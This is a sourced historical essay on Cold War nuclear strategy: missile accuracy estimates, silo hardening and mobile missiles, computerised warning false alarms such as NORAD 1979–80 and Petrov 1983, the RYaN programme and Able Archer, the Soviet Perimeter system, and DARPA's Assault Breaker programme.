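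Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense who had worked on the arms talks, warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that the nuclear balance was becoming dangerously unstable. Over the next few years, critics of the agreements developed the argument into a scenario in which the Soviets used some of their ICBMs to destroy the American ones. The United States would still have its submarines and bombers, but submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos and bombers took hours to arrive. The president could only attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets had enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so he might give in. By the end of the decade, people were saying that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs. If each carried ten warheads, there would be two for each American silo.

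Those who held this view expected a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived in the middle or later part of the decade. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, a September 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger foresaw five to seven dangerous years, but noted that nobody could cite a Soviet authority who held the theory.

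Even if the Soviets could have hit the silos, most American warheads were elsewhere. In 1980 the United States had 24 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 50 per cent on submarines. The CIA estimated that the submarines and bombers could each destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. A Soviet leader who struck first would have had to risk his country's destruction and rely on the American president's reluctance to use them.

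The alarm also depended on estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. In 1974 American agencies thought the new Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres, and that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 metres. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts the government had asked to reassess the intelligence, challenged these figures, and later estimates used about 400 metres. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three missiles. American analysts apparently took them for the next generation arriving early, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres.

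The Soviet test results that Podvig found give about 400 metres for the improved SS-17, and the other two performed similarly. Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400 metres. Accuracy in war could have been worse, because the tests covered only about 6,300 kilometres and a missile aimed at the United States would have flown 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig converted the results to CEP, because Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, which is about 2.3 times as large. The table applies the formula to these estimates, again with a lethal radius of 300 metres. The last column uses Podvig's assumptions that 85 per cent of the missiles work and that the explosion of one warhead does not destroy the next.

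| CEP | Source of the figure | Chance that one working warhead destroys a silo | Chance with two warheads, each 85 per cent reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet figure for the first SS-17 and SS-18 | 12% | 19% |
| 470 m | American estimate for these missiles, 1974 | 25% | 37% |
| 400 m | Soviet tests of the improved SS-17 | 32% | 47% |
| 280 m | American estimate for the improved missiles, upper end | 55% | 72% |
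| 220 m | American estimate for the improved missiles, lower end | 72% | 85% |

In 1981 American intelligence reported that two Soviet warheads would have a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, which falls within the range in the last two rows. At the accuracy the Soviets measured, about half of the silos would have survived, or somewhat fewer against the improved SS-18, whose warheads had a yield of 500 kilotons. The Soviet Union had enough missiles for the attack, with 226 improved SS-18s in service by 1982. But it decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983 and first deployed them in 1988. Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union did not reach the capability reported in 1981 until 1991, and then only barely. American analysts had corrected part of their mistake in 1985, when they raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from 220 to about 390 metres.

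This perceived gap helped justify the MX, an American ICBM with room for about ten accurate warheads, and the Trident II submarine missile. The Air Force had started working towards a new ICBM in the early 1970s, before the Soviets had deployed any MIRVed missile, so the gap does not explain the MX's origin. It mainly affected the argument over where to put the missile. President Carter wanted to move the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, where residents objected. President Reagan rejected that plan, and Congress rejected the one he proposed instead. In April 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended 100 MX missiles and a small mobile missile with one warhead. It reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and proposed putting the MX in the existing Minuteman silos that had been considered vulnerable.

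### Harder silos and missiles on the move

The Soviet Union had much more to fear from accurate warheads because, by American estimates, it had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs in 1980, most of them in silos. Its worries began in the late 1960s, when researchers at two military and industrial institutes warned that American MIRVs would threaten the silos. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed one of the institutes, told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter an attack. Others wanted to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which were useful mainly for striking first. The dispute was so fierce that it became known as the "small civil war". Mozzhorin's side won, and the missiles deployed from 1974 went into stronger silos.

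This is one of the clearest cases of the Soviet Union reacting to an American capability, although that capability was still under development. Soviet engineers also designed the guidance systems of the new missiles so that crews could launch them two and a half to three minutes after an attack on the silo. From 1977 to 1979 the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions to test whether missile electronics and warheads could withstand radiation. The electronics were the weak point. Redesigning the guidance systems was slow and expensive because the radiation-resistant parts performed worse and failed more often.

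Much of the hardening was never finished. In 1979 the Soviet Union had 1,398 silos, of which 334 could withstand 1,500 psi and 520 only 30 psi. In 1985 there were still 500 of the weakest kind. American analysts estimated that Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 psi or more. They overestimated both the accuracy and the protection of Soviet missiles. In 1978 they estimated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. The Soviet figure for 1979 was about 300, including more than 200 with several warheads each. Those missiles could still do terrible damage to the United States, but fewer would survive as American warheads became more accurate.

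American missiles kept getting more accurate. In the late 1970s the Air Force began fitting the Minuteman III with a new warhead, the Mk 12A, that was better at destroying silos, and the United States was developing cruise missiles. Soviet leaders feared they would slip back into inferiority. The obvious alternative to stronger silos was to make missiles hard to find. The Soviet Union had been trying to build a mobile ICBM since the 1960s. It started work on the Temp-2S in 1969 and planned to deploy about 260, but gave it up in the SALT II arms agreement of 1979. In 1977 it began work on the truck-mounted Topol. The first entered service in 1985, and by 1990 there were 288. Missiles on railway cars followed in 1987.

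The Topol carried one warhead with a CEP of 350 to 430 metres, too inaccurate to be much use against silos, but it could survive an attack and retaliate. The Soviet Union also developed a warhead that steered itself by radar as it fell, which would have made its missiles far more accurate, but shelved the project from 1980 to 1984. Podvig thinks a government seeking a first-strike capability would have continued it. The Soviets may also have had trouble with the technology, but the decision is hard to reconcile with the American belief that they were racing to be able to destroy the Minuteman force.

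Reagan's officials argued that the Trident II would make silos untenable and so encourage the Soviets to replace big missiles in silos with smaller mobile ones. By then the Soviet programme to build the mobile Topol missile was several years old, and the Trident II did not enter service until 1990. The Trident II can only have reinforced a decision already made, though earlier American missiles may have encouraged that decision.

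Moscow also tried to deal with American accuracy through negotiation. In the summer of 1982 it proposed banning cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres and limiting the number of new American missile submarines. The United States wanted to cut the heavy Soviet ICBMs instead, and each government described the other's best weapons as destabilising.

### Who was reacting to whom

Historians disagree about how much of the push for accuracy was a reaction to the other side. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie attributed the precision of missiles to the people who built and bought guidance systems, such as Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT, which kept offering better instruments, and to the officers who found uses for them. He argued that neither the natural progress of technology nor decisions by presidents explained it. He compared nuclear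 politics to office politics, which outsiders find complicated and dull, and thought people overlooked it because they expected grander causes. On this view, the services and laboratories often cited the Soviet threat to Congress to justify accuracy they already wanted. The history of the MX missile fits this view quite well.

Podvig similarly thinks that the inertia of the defence industry drove the Soviet build-up, and that the government chose three MIRVed missiles instead of one largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on silos. Soviet planners intended to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then stop, while American intelligence expected about 10,000 by 1988. However, he sees the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a response to the Soviet programme and to a threat that Americans had exaggerated.

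Brendan Green and Austin Long, two American political scientists, see much more reaction in Moscow. Their 2017 article *The MAD Who Wasn't There* argues that Soviet leaders did not believe mutual assured destruction (MAD) was permanent. Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. In *Variable MADness*, Long writes that the CIA estimated the Soviets were spending 16 to 18 per cent of their national income on defence, probably at least twice the American share, and that they still fell behind in accuracy, quiet submarines and intelligence. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* adds that the United States learned to track submarines and mobile missiles, so the weapons the Soviets relied on to survive accurate warheads were also becoming less safe.

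*Red Glare* (Long, 2018) cites a 1981 remark by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without starting a war. It also mentions Soviet calculations that by the mid-1990s a retaliatory strike might hit only 100 American targets. Andropov's remark shows fear, though his job gave him some interest in emphasising foreign threats. The calculations are better evidence, because planners made them for use within the government. Someone replying to Long's essay objected that the Soviet Union could easily have kept its ability to retaliate, and that its leaders feared Americans would believe they could win a nuclear war. The distinction matters less than it seems, since either fear would have led a Soviet planner to build mobile missiles.

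Interviews with former Soviet officials, collected after the Cold War, suggest that each side suspected the other of planning to strike first. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the Soviet high command saw on satellite photographs that American silos stood close together and had rather little protection. It concluded that the Americans must mean to fire first, since the missiles would not survive a Soviet attack. American analysts were drawing a similar conclusion about the Soviets from the size of the SS-18.

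The three accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they explain different things. MacKenzie best explains why American engineers started pursuing accuracy, and Podvig best explains the size and timing of the Soviet force. Green and Long are most persuasive about the late 1970s and 1980s, when mobile missiles became a Soviet priority. But Soviet leaders who feared that American warheads could soon destroy their silos still left more than a third of those silos able to withstand only 30 psi of blast pressure in 1985. They may have lacked the money to strengthen them, or decided that no silo could be made strong enough.

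## Computerised warning and the shrinking time to decide

A missile in a weak silo can still deter an attack if it can be launched before the enemy's warheads arrive. Before then, sensors must detect the attack, officers must decide that it is real, the country's leader must order a launch, and the order must reach the crews. A bomber attack would have allowed hours for this. By the end of 1983, some missiles allowed ten minutes or less. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave more of the work to computers, which several times gave false warnings of attack.

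### Counting the minutes

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach the other superpower, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US Senators Hart and Goldwater. Radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so the chain of northern radars the United States built in the early 1960s gave only about 15 minutes of warning. In the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines raised this to 25–30 minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives these warning times, and puts the warning from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles at only three to seven minutes.

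People then had to judge the warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the first step, which took place at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watched for attacks from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its command director called the sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a telephone conference, in which he told the other command posts whether a launch threatened North America. According to the official account, this took just under six minutes in November 1979. The president then had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff in those years. The table subtracts the time for both steps from the warning time, and assumes that Soviet leaders needed as long as American ones.

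| Attack | Time from launch to impact | Warning | Time left after assessment and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | About 30 minutes | 25 to 30 minutes, from satellites | 12 to 21 minutes |
| Missile from a submarine near the coast | Often 15 minutes or less | 3 to 7 minutes, from radars | None |
| Pershing II from West Germany | About 10 minutes | Less than 10 minutes | Less than 1 minute |

Officers also had to encode and send the launch order, and the missile crews had to check it. Even the ICBM row overstates the time available, because submarine missiles fired at the same moment could destroy command posts and radars long before the ICBMs arrived.

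At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a phone call about an apparent submarine missile attack. A radar on the West Coast had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon (Odom, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). The radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

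The Soviet Union had the least time to decide. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany in response to new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the first arrived in December 1983. The two governments disagreed about whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow, which was about 2,000 kilometres from its bases. American officials gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, which put the city out of reach, while Soviet officials put it at 2,500 kilometres. Each side had a motive for its figure, since the Americans wanted to show that the missile did not threaten the Soviet leadership and the Soviets were trying to persuade West Europeans to refuse it.

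Even at the shorter range, the Pershing II could reach targets in Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. American submarines had been able to strike Moscow with little warning since the 1960s, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy a buried command post. The Pershing II warhead steered by radar in its last seconds, which made it accurate enough to threaten one.

In an instruction of February 1983, which the defector Oleg Gordievsky later published, the KGB estimated that the Soviet Union would have roughly 20 minutes to react to ICBMs from the United States once Soviet officers had worked out where the missiles were heading. It estimated that the Pershing II would take four to six minutes to reach distant targets in the Soviet Union. A missile on an ordinary ballistic path takes about ten minutes to fly 1,800 kilometres, so the KGB's Pershing II estimate was probably about half the real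 time.

### Machines to watch and to pass on orders

In 1972 NORAD began to link its warning systems into one computer network. By the end of the decade, the satellites and the newest radars sent their data straight to four command posts: NORAD itself, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers combined the data and sent the result to the other three posts. Officers at those three posts therefore had two views of any attack by submarine missiles, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

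The Soviet Union was also automating its command and warning systems. From 1967 it developed a system called Signal that could send missile units any of 30 prepared orders from headquarters. Later it built Oko ("eye"), a set of satellites that watched the American missile fields, with a control centre and computers at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow.

The growing accuracy of warheads aimed at silos made launch on warning tempting. In the late 1970s American war planners added an option to launch while under attack. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought this weakened an older safeguard, waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way or had landed.

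The Soviet government probably kept immediate launch on warning as an option, as the Americans did, although popular accounts often describe it as compulsory in Soviet doctrine. Soviet planners spent a great deal on mobile missiles meant to survive an attack and on a way to retaliate after their leaders were dead. They would have needed neither if their government had been certain to fire on warning.

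A false alarm could now do more harm, and alarms were frequent. In 1979 American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about heat sources, changes to sensors and similar events, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Some of these conferences were about real missiles, because the Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 a year, as Brown (1980) told the president in *False Missile Alerts*. Over those 18 months four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level, which would have brought in the president, had never been used.

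Precautions often started before anyone had finished assessing the alarm. In March 1980 the Soviets fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the computed path of one reached Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that SAC changed its readiness at 21:30. At 21:32 the threat assessment conference opened and the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes later officers ended the conference because the missiles had come down in Soviet Kamchatka.

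### A simulated attack on a live display

On 9 November 1979, computer displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed the same massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president on board.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded to Brzezinski an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. A simulated attack used to test the computer had reached the live display. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensor data did not match it. The satellites were working normally but detected no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles, though the display showed more than 200. According to Brown, officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

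The best-known account is that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive considers misleading. According to the Archive, the simulation was software for testing the warning computers, and nobody could explain how it moved to the live display. The US Space Force also describes a planned test of new software, which was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. The press reported the training-tape account at the time after Pentagon briefings, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats it. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he was still not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of money.

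Brown's timing is also open to question. A document published by the National Security Archive indicates that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. The two times may be measured from different moments. If they aren't, the command with the most data was still wrong two minutes after the point when, by Brown's account, everyone had settled the matter. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false, but by then they were defending their command's reputation.

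Another part of the story may be legend. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three that morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour, and he was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. But Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether the early-morning call took place, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory.

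The Soviet reaction is better documented. Press reports appeared within two days, and on 14 November Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message calling such an alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". The State Department's Office of the Historian quotes him complaining that nobody had told the president or the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, found the draft gratuitously insulting and thought the Soviets had good reason to worry. The Soviets answered that they had not meant to start a quarrel.

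This exchange is one of the few documented cases of Soviet leaders responding directly to a fault in American computers, in this case with a complaint. It is unclear whether their sensors had detected the American alert or they had only read about it. The difference could matter a great deal in a crisis, because each side's precautions might set off the other's. When reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction in 1980, an official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

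### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages to check that its lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980 a part that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody acted on these figures, though NORAD started an investigation.

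At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut the engines down but stay on board. Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles and then 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly already landed.

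The Pentagon's duty officer opened a conference and then raised it to a threat assessment. The senators thought he did so to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the change set off more precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already ruled there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time real ICBMs would have landed.

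Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD quickly said it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

Officers could tell that the missiles did not exist because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts showed different numbers. Brown explained to Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that NORAD's own display had stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by another route. But NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. It later installed a display that showed this and removed the missile count from the test message. According to NORAD talking points published by the National Security Archive, SAC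 was no longer to put its bombers on alert unless NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly.

The Pentagon blamed a circuit that cost 46 cents. A fault that changed zeros to twos could produce most of the missile counts, such as 2, 200 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the six that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. The day after the first alert, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the mysteries in this and earlier incidents had so disturbed the Defense Department that it had ordered a review of the whole system. Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin of Brown's July report that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

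Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines' mistake. Brown told Carter in private that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that the situation was very serious. He advised Carter to fix it with as little publicity as possible. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that officials blamed chips and tapes to avoid admitting faults in how they had organised the system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provided some evidence for this. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, its 1981 report, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers, and in 1985 the GAO found that the false events had not stopped.

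People caught every one of these alarms, but on 3 June they took half an hour to close the matter despite direct evidence from the sensors that nothing was coming. The senators also asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of meaningless data. Crews that have learned to distrust their displays take longer to respond to a correct warning.

### Five missiles on the Soviet display

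Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at Serpukhov-15 reported an American ICBM heading for the Soviet Union, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, treated the warning as false. He had been trained to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles and could see no reason to start a war with five. He did not fully trust the new satellites. Soviet ground radars still showed nothing several minutes later.

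Investigators found that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that, from the satellite's orbit, made it look like rocket engines. Engineers later reduced the risk by comparing the data with those of a satellite in a different orbit. The Americans had similarly guarded against false alarms by using both heat sensors and radar. Petrov was also waiting for radar confirmation, but radar could have confirmed an ICBM only in the second half of its flight.

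The evidence for this episode is weaker than for the American ones. It comes mostly from interviews Petrov gave in the 1990s and later, and from General Yuri Votintsev, the superior who first received his report and made the story public. Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors at once that the alarm was false. Both men say Votintsev praised Petrov at first. Petrov said that he never received the promised reward because it would have embarrassed the people responsible for the satellites, and that he was reprimanded for not filling in the duty log.

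The popular claim that one man's refusal prevented a nuclear war goes beyond this evidence. Petrov could not launch anything. If he had confirmed the attack, a launch would still have required more senior officers, and finally the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to act on a report of five missiles while their radars showed none. They might well have waited, but they would have had only minutes to decide. The Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were extremely bad. Blair thought the false alarm was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

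### RYaN and the autumn of 1983

If missiles could arrive within ten minutes, Soviet intelligence had a strong reason to look for signs of an attack before launch. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, started a worldwide operation called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government offices, unusual activity at blood banks and movements of the people who would carry out an attack. In March 1983 President Reagan announced his plan for a missile defence and called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world". Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, had the effort redoubled, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

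RYaN included a computer model meant to warn when Soviet weakness might tempt the Americans to strike first. The best description of it is in a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, completed in February 1990. The model compared the overall strength of the two countries using about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, with American strength set at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or more and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 the model rated it at 45.

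A radar can count missiles, but no measurement can show that one country's strength is 45 per cent of another's, so the result of the KGB's computer model depended on the weights its analysts had chosen. The reports from abroad had a similar weakness. Gordievsky, who worked at the KGB's London station while secretly spying for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, officers there reported ones they did not believe. These reports gave Moscow more signs to worry about.

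In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded, according to American intelligence records described in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, *Washington Post*). The 1990 review concluded that Soviet leaders had probably seriously feared an attack, and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

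The historian Simon Miles rejected this account in 2020. Using archives from former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, he found that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers had followed Able Archer calmly, as an exercise they recognised. He argued that the war scare was largely a myth that formed afterwards. The National Security Archive (2014) acknowledged in the introduction to its own document collection that some people doubt there was a war scare at all.

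The two sides rely on different evidence. The 1990 panel had American intelligence reports, including defectors' accounts, but could not see inside the Soviet government. Miles had files from countries that the Soviet Union might not have told about its worst fears. If the American records are accurate, the alert in East Germany was real, but it need not mean that Moscow expected war. SAC, for example, had started its bombers' engines twice in June 1980 without believing that the Soviets were attacking.

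The KGB's instructions are good evidence that Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack in the early 1980s. There is much less evidence that they expected one in the second week of November 1983. Miles's findings make it unlikely that the computer model caused the alert, though it may have worsened the general mood.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also had to consider that an attack might kill them before they could decide. They built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, for that situation. The fullest description of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop it, and David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed him.

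The system was mostly dormant in ordinary times, but a senior official could switch it on in a crisis or after an uncertain warning. It then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If it detected such signs, it checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared within perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut itself down on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.

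If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep underground bunker. Hoffman describes three officers in a globe-shaped shelter who had to decide whether to launch a few command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. The rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles, which would then fire. The transmitters had to work through nuclear explosions and jamming.

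The computer's job was therefore to determine whether an attack had happened and whether the leadership was out of reach. Launching required at least two human decisions, one by the official who switched the system on and one by the crew. But the system greatly shortened the chain of command, and Blair was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people with so much automation.

It is less certain that the Soviet Union never built a fully automatic version. Several former Soviet officials gave American interviewers conflicting answers about it in the early 1990s.

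| Witness | Position | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The system existed, was for use only in a crisis, and would launch all missiles automatically |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on strategy to the Chief of the General Staff | The Soviets considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser to the Central Committee on strategic arms | The system was operating by the early 1980s, but an official had to activate it |
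| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

So Surikov said that Korobushin had advised against a system that Korobushin said was in service. Some of the contradiction disappears if the witnesses were describing two designs, an automatic one that the General Staff rejected and one with a human crew that it accepted. Hoffman reports that sequence, and Pavel Podvig also says that the system needed a person to act. The command rocket is the best-established part of the system. It was a modified SS-17 ICBM that engineers began developing in 1974 and flight-tested from 1979. The system entered service in January 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter still existed. The sensors and the rules that governed them are known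 almost entirely from testimony.

Development began five years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershing II, so that missile cannot have been the original reason for the project. The Soviets had been working on ways to keep control of their missiles since at least the Signal system of 1967, and American submarine missiles already gave them little warning. The Pershing II and the accurate submarine missiles of the 1980s may have made the project seem more urgent.

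The United States had solved the same problem with rockets earlier. From 1967 the Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters in their noses. In this Emergency Rocket Communications System, commanders would have recorded a launch order for the missiles to broadcast to bombers, submarines and missile crews. The rockets had no sensors to detect whether the leadership was dead. The United States relied on command aircraft to keep someone with authority alive, and the emergency take-offs of 1979 and 1980 were part of that arrangement. Soviet designers may have copied the idea from the American rockets, but any country with spare ICBMs and vulnerable cables could have thought of it.

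### Did a secret system make war less likely?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter reduced the danger of accidental war. Suppose a Soviet leader receives a warning of incoming missiles and has ten minutes to decide whether to launch. If he waits and the warning is true, the attack may kill him, destroy his command posts and leave the country unable to retaliate. If he fires and the warning is false, he has started a nuclear war. With Perimeter, he could switch on the system and wait, and retaliation would follow if the attack was real but not if the warning was false. The Russian space historian Aleksandr Zheleznyakov described the system's purpose more bluntly as calming the hotheads.

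The usual objection is that the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and a threat cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirises the same mistake, with the Soviets building a doomsday machine and delaying its announcement. The objection is correct about deterrence. An American planner who believed in the early 1980s that a few accurate warheads could paralyse the Soviet command would not have known of the system meant to defeat such an attack. If Soviet leaders wanted to discourage one, they should have announced Perimeter, or at least let it leak. Americans learned the details only after the Cold War.

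But Yarynich's argument is about the Soviet leader's own temptation to fire early, and only the leader had to know about the system for it to reduce that temptation. The argument is weaker on whether he would have trusted the system enough to wait. It had never been used in a war, and its sensors might not have survived one. He would also have had to leave the decision to retaliate to a few officers he had probably never met. No published Soviet document shows that any leader thought about a warning in the way Yarynich described, or that anyone consulted the system during the alarm of September 1983, more than a year before it entered service.

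Perimeter also created a new risk. If an official had switched it on and then forgotten to switch it off, or been unable to, its sensors could have registered a nuclear accident combined with a breakdown in communications as a successful attack on Moscow. The duty crew would then have been the only safeguard, with no contact with anyone who could have told them there had been no attack.

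## Smart weapons, AI and a missile shield: American plans and Soviet replies

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret even after it worked, while the United States publicised several military computing projects years before they were ready, largely because the Pentagon needed Congress to pay for them. This publicity was partly a choice, since the Pentagon developed its first stealth aircraft in secret during the same years. Because of the publicity, Soviet planners had to decide how to respond to weapons that existed mainly as plans.

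### Assault Breaker

In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in central Europe than NATO. They planned to attack in waves, with the second pouring through any gap the first made. To stop the second wave before it reached the front, NATO would have had to send aircraft through strong air defences or use nuclear weapons. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, started Assault Breaker, a programme to stop the second wave with conventional missiles. It was not a strategic system, but if it worked, NATO would have less need to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

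GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD’s Assault Breaker* (1981) describes how an attack would proceed. An aircraft flies behind NATO's front line and searches enemy territory with a radar that detects moving vehicles. It sends the data to a ground station, where computers pick out likely targets and a commander decides which to attack. The radar then follows both the chosen column and the missile, and sends the missile corrections because the tanks keep moving. Without corrections, a missile that took three minutes to arrive would land 1.5 kilometres behind a column travelling at 30 kilometres an hour. Over the column, the missile releases about 20 submunitions, small weapons that find the tanks on their own.

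*Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a study commissioned by DARPA, describes two kinds of submunition that the agency tried. One kind fell to a height of a few hundred metres and then glided, sweeping its heat sensor across a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide. When it found something that matched a tank, it flew into the target and set off its warhead. The other, the Skeet, scanned the ground as it fell and fired a metal slug at the tank from roughly 100 metres away.

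The demonstration was to cost about $130 million. The Army and Air Force estimated that equipping the two American corps in central Europe would cost about $5.3 billion, including $4.2 billion for the Army's missile system. GAO doubted that the planned tests would justify such a commitment. The radar could not tell a tank from a truck, so the system might waste its missiles on trucks. The Air Force saw a medium to high risk that jamming or ground echoes would defeat the radar, and an Army study called the test conditions benign.

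DARPA flew 14 missiles in 1981 and 1982, and most of the flights had problems, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The last round of tests used a ground radar in place of the airborne one. After several failures, five gliding submunitions each hit a different stationary tank. The Skeets hit nothing. Van Atta and colleagues report general agreement that the programme had demonstrated the main features of the concept. The directory says DARPA stopped the programme in late 1982 because of its cost and limited success. Both judgements can be true, because most of the parts had worked at some point but nobody had used the whole system against moving tanks.

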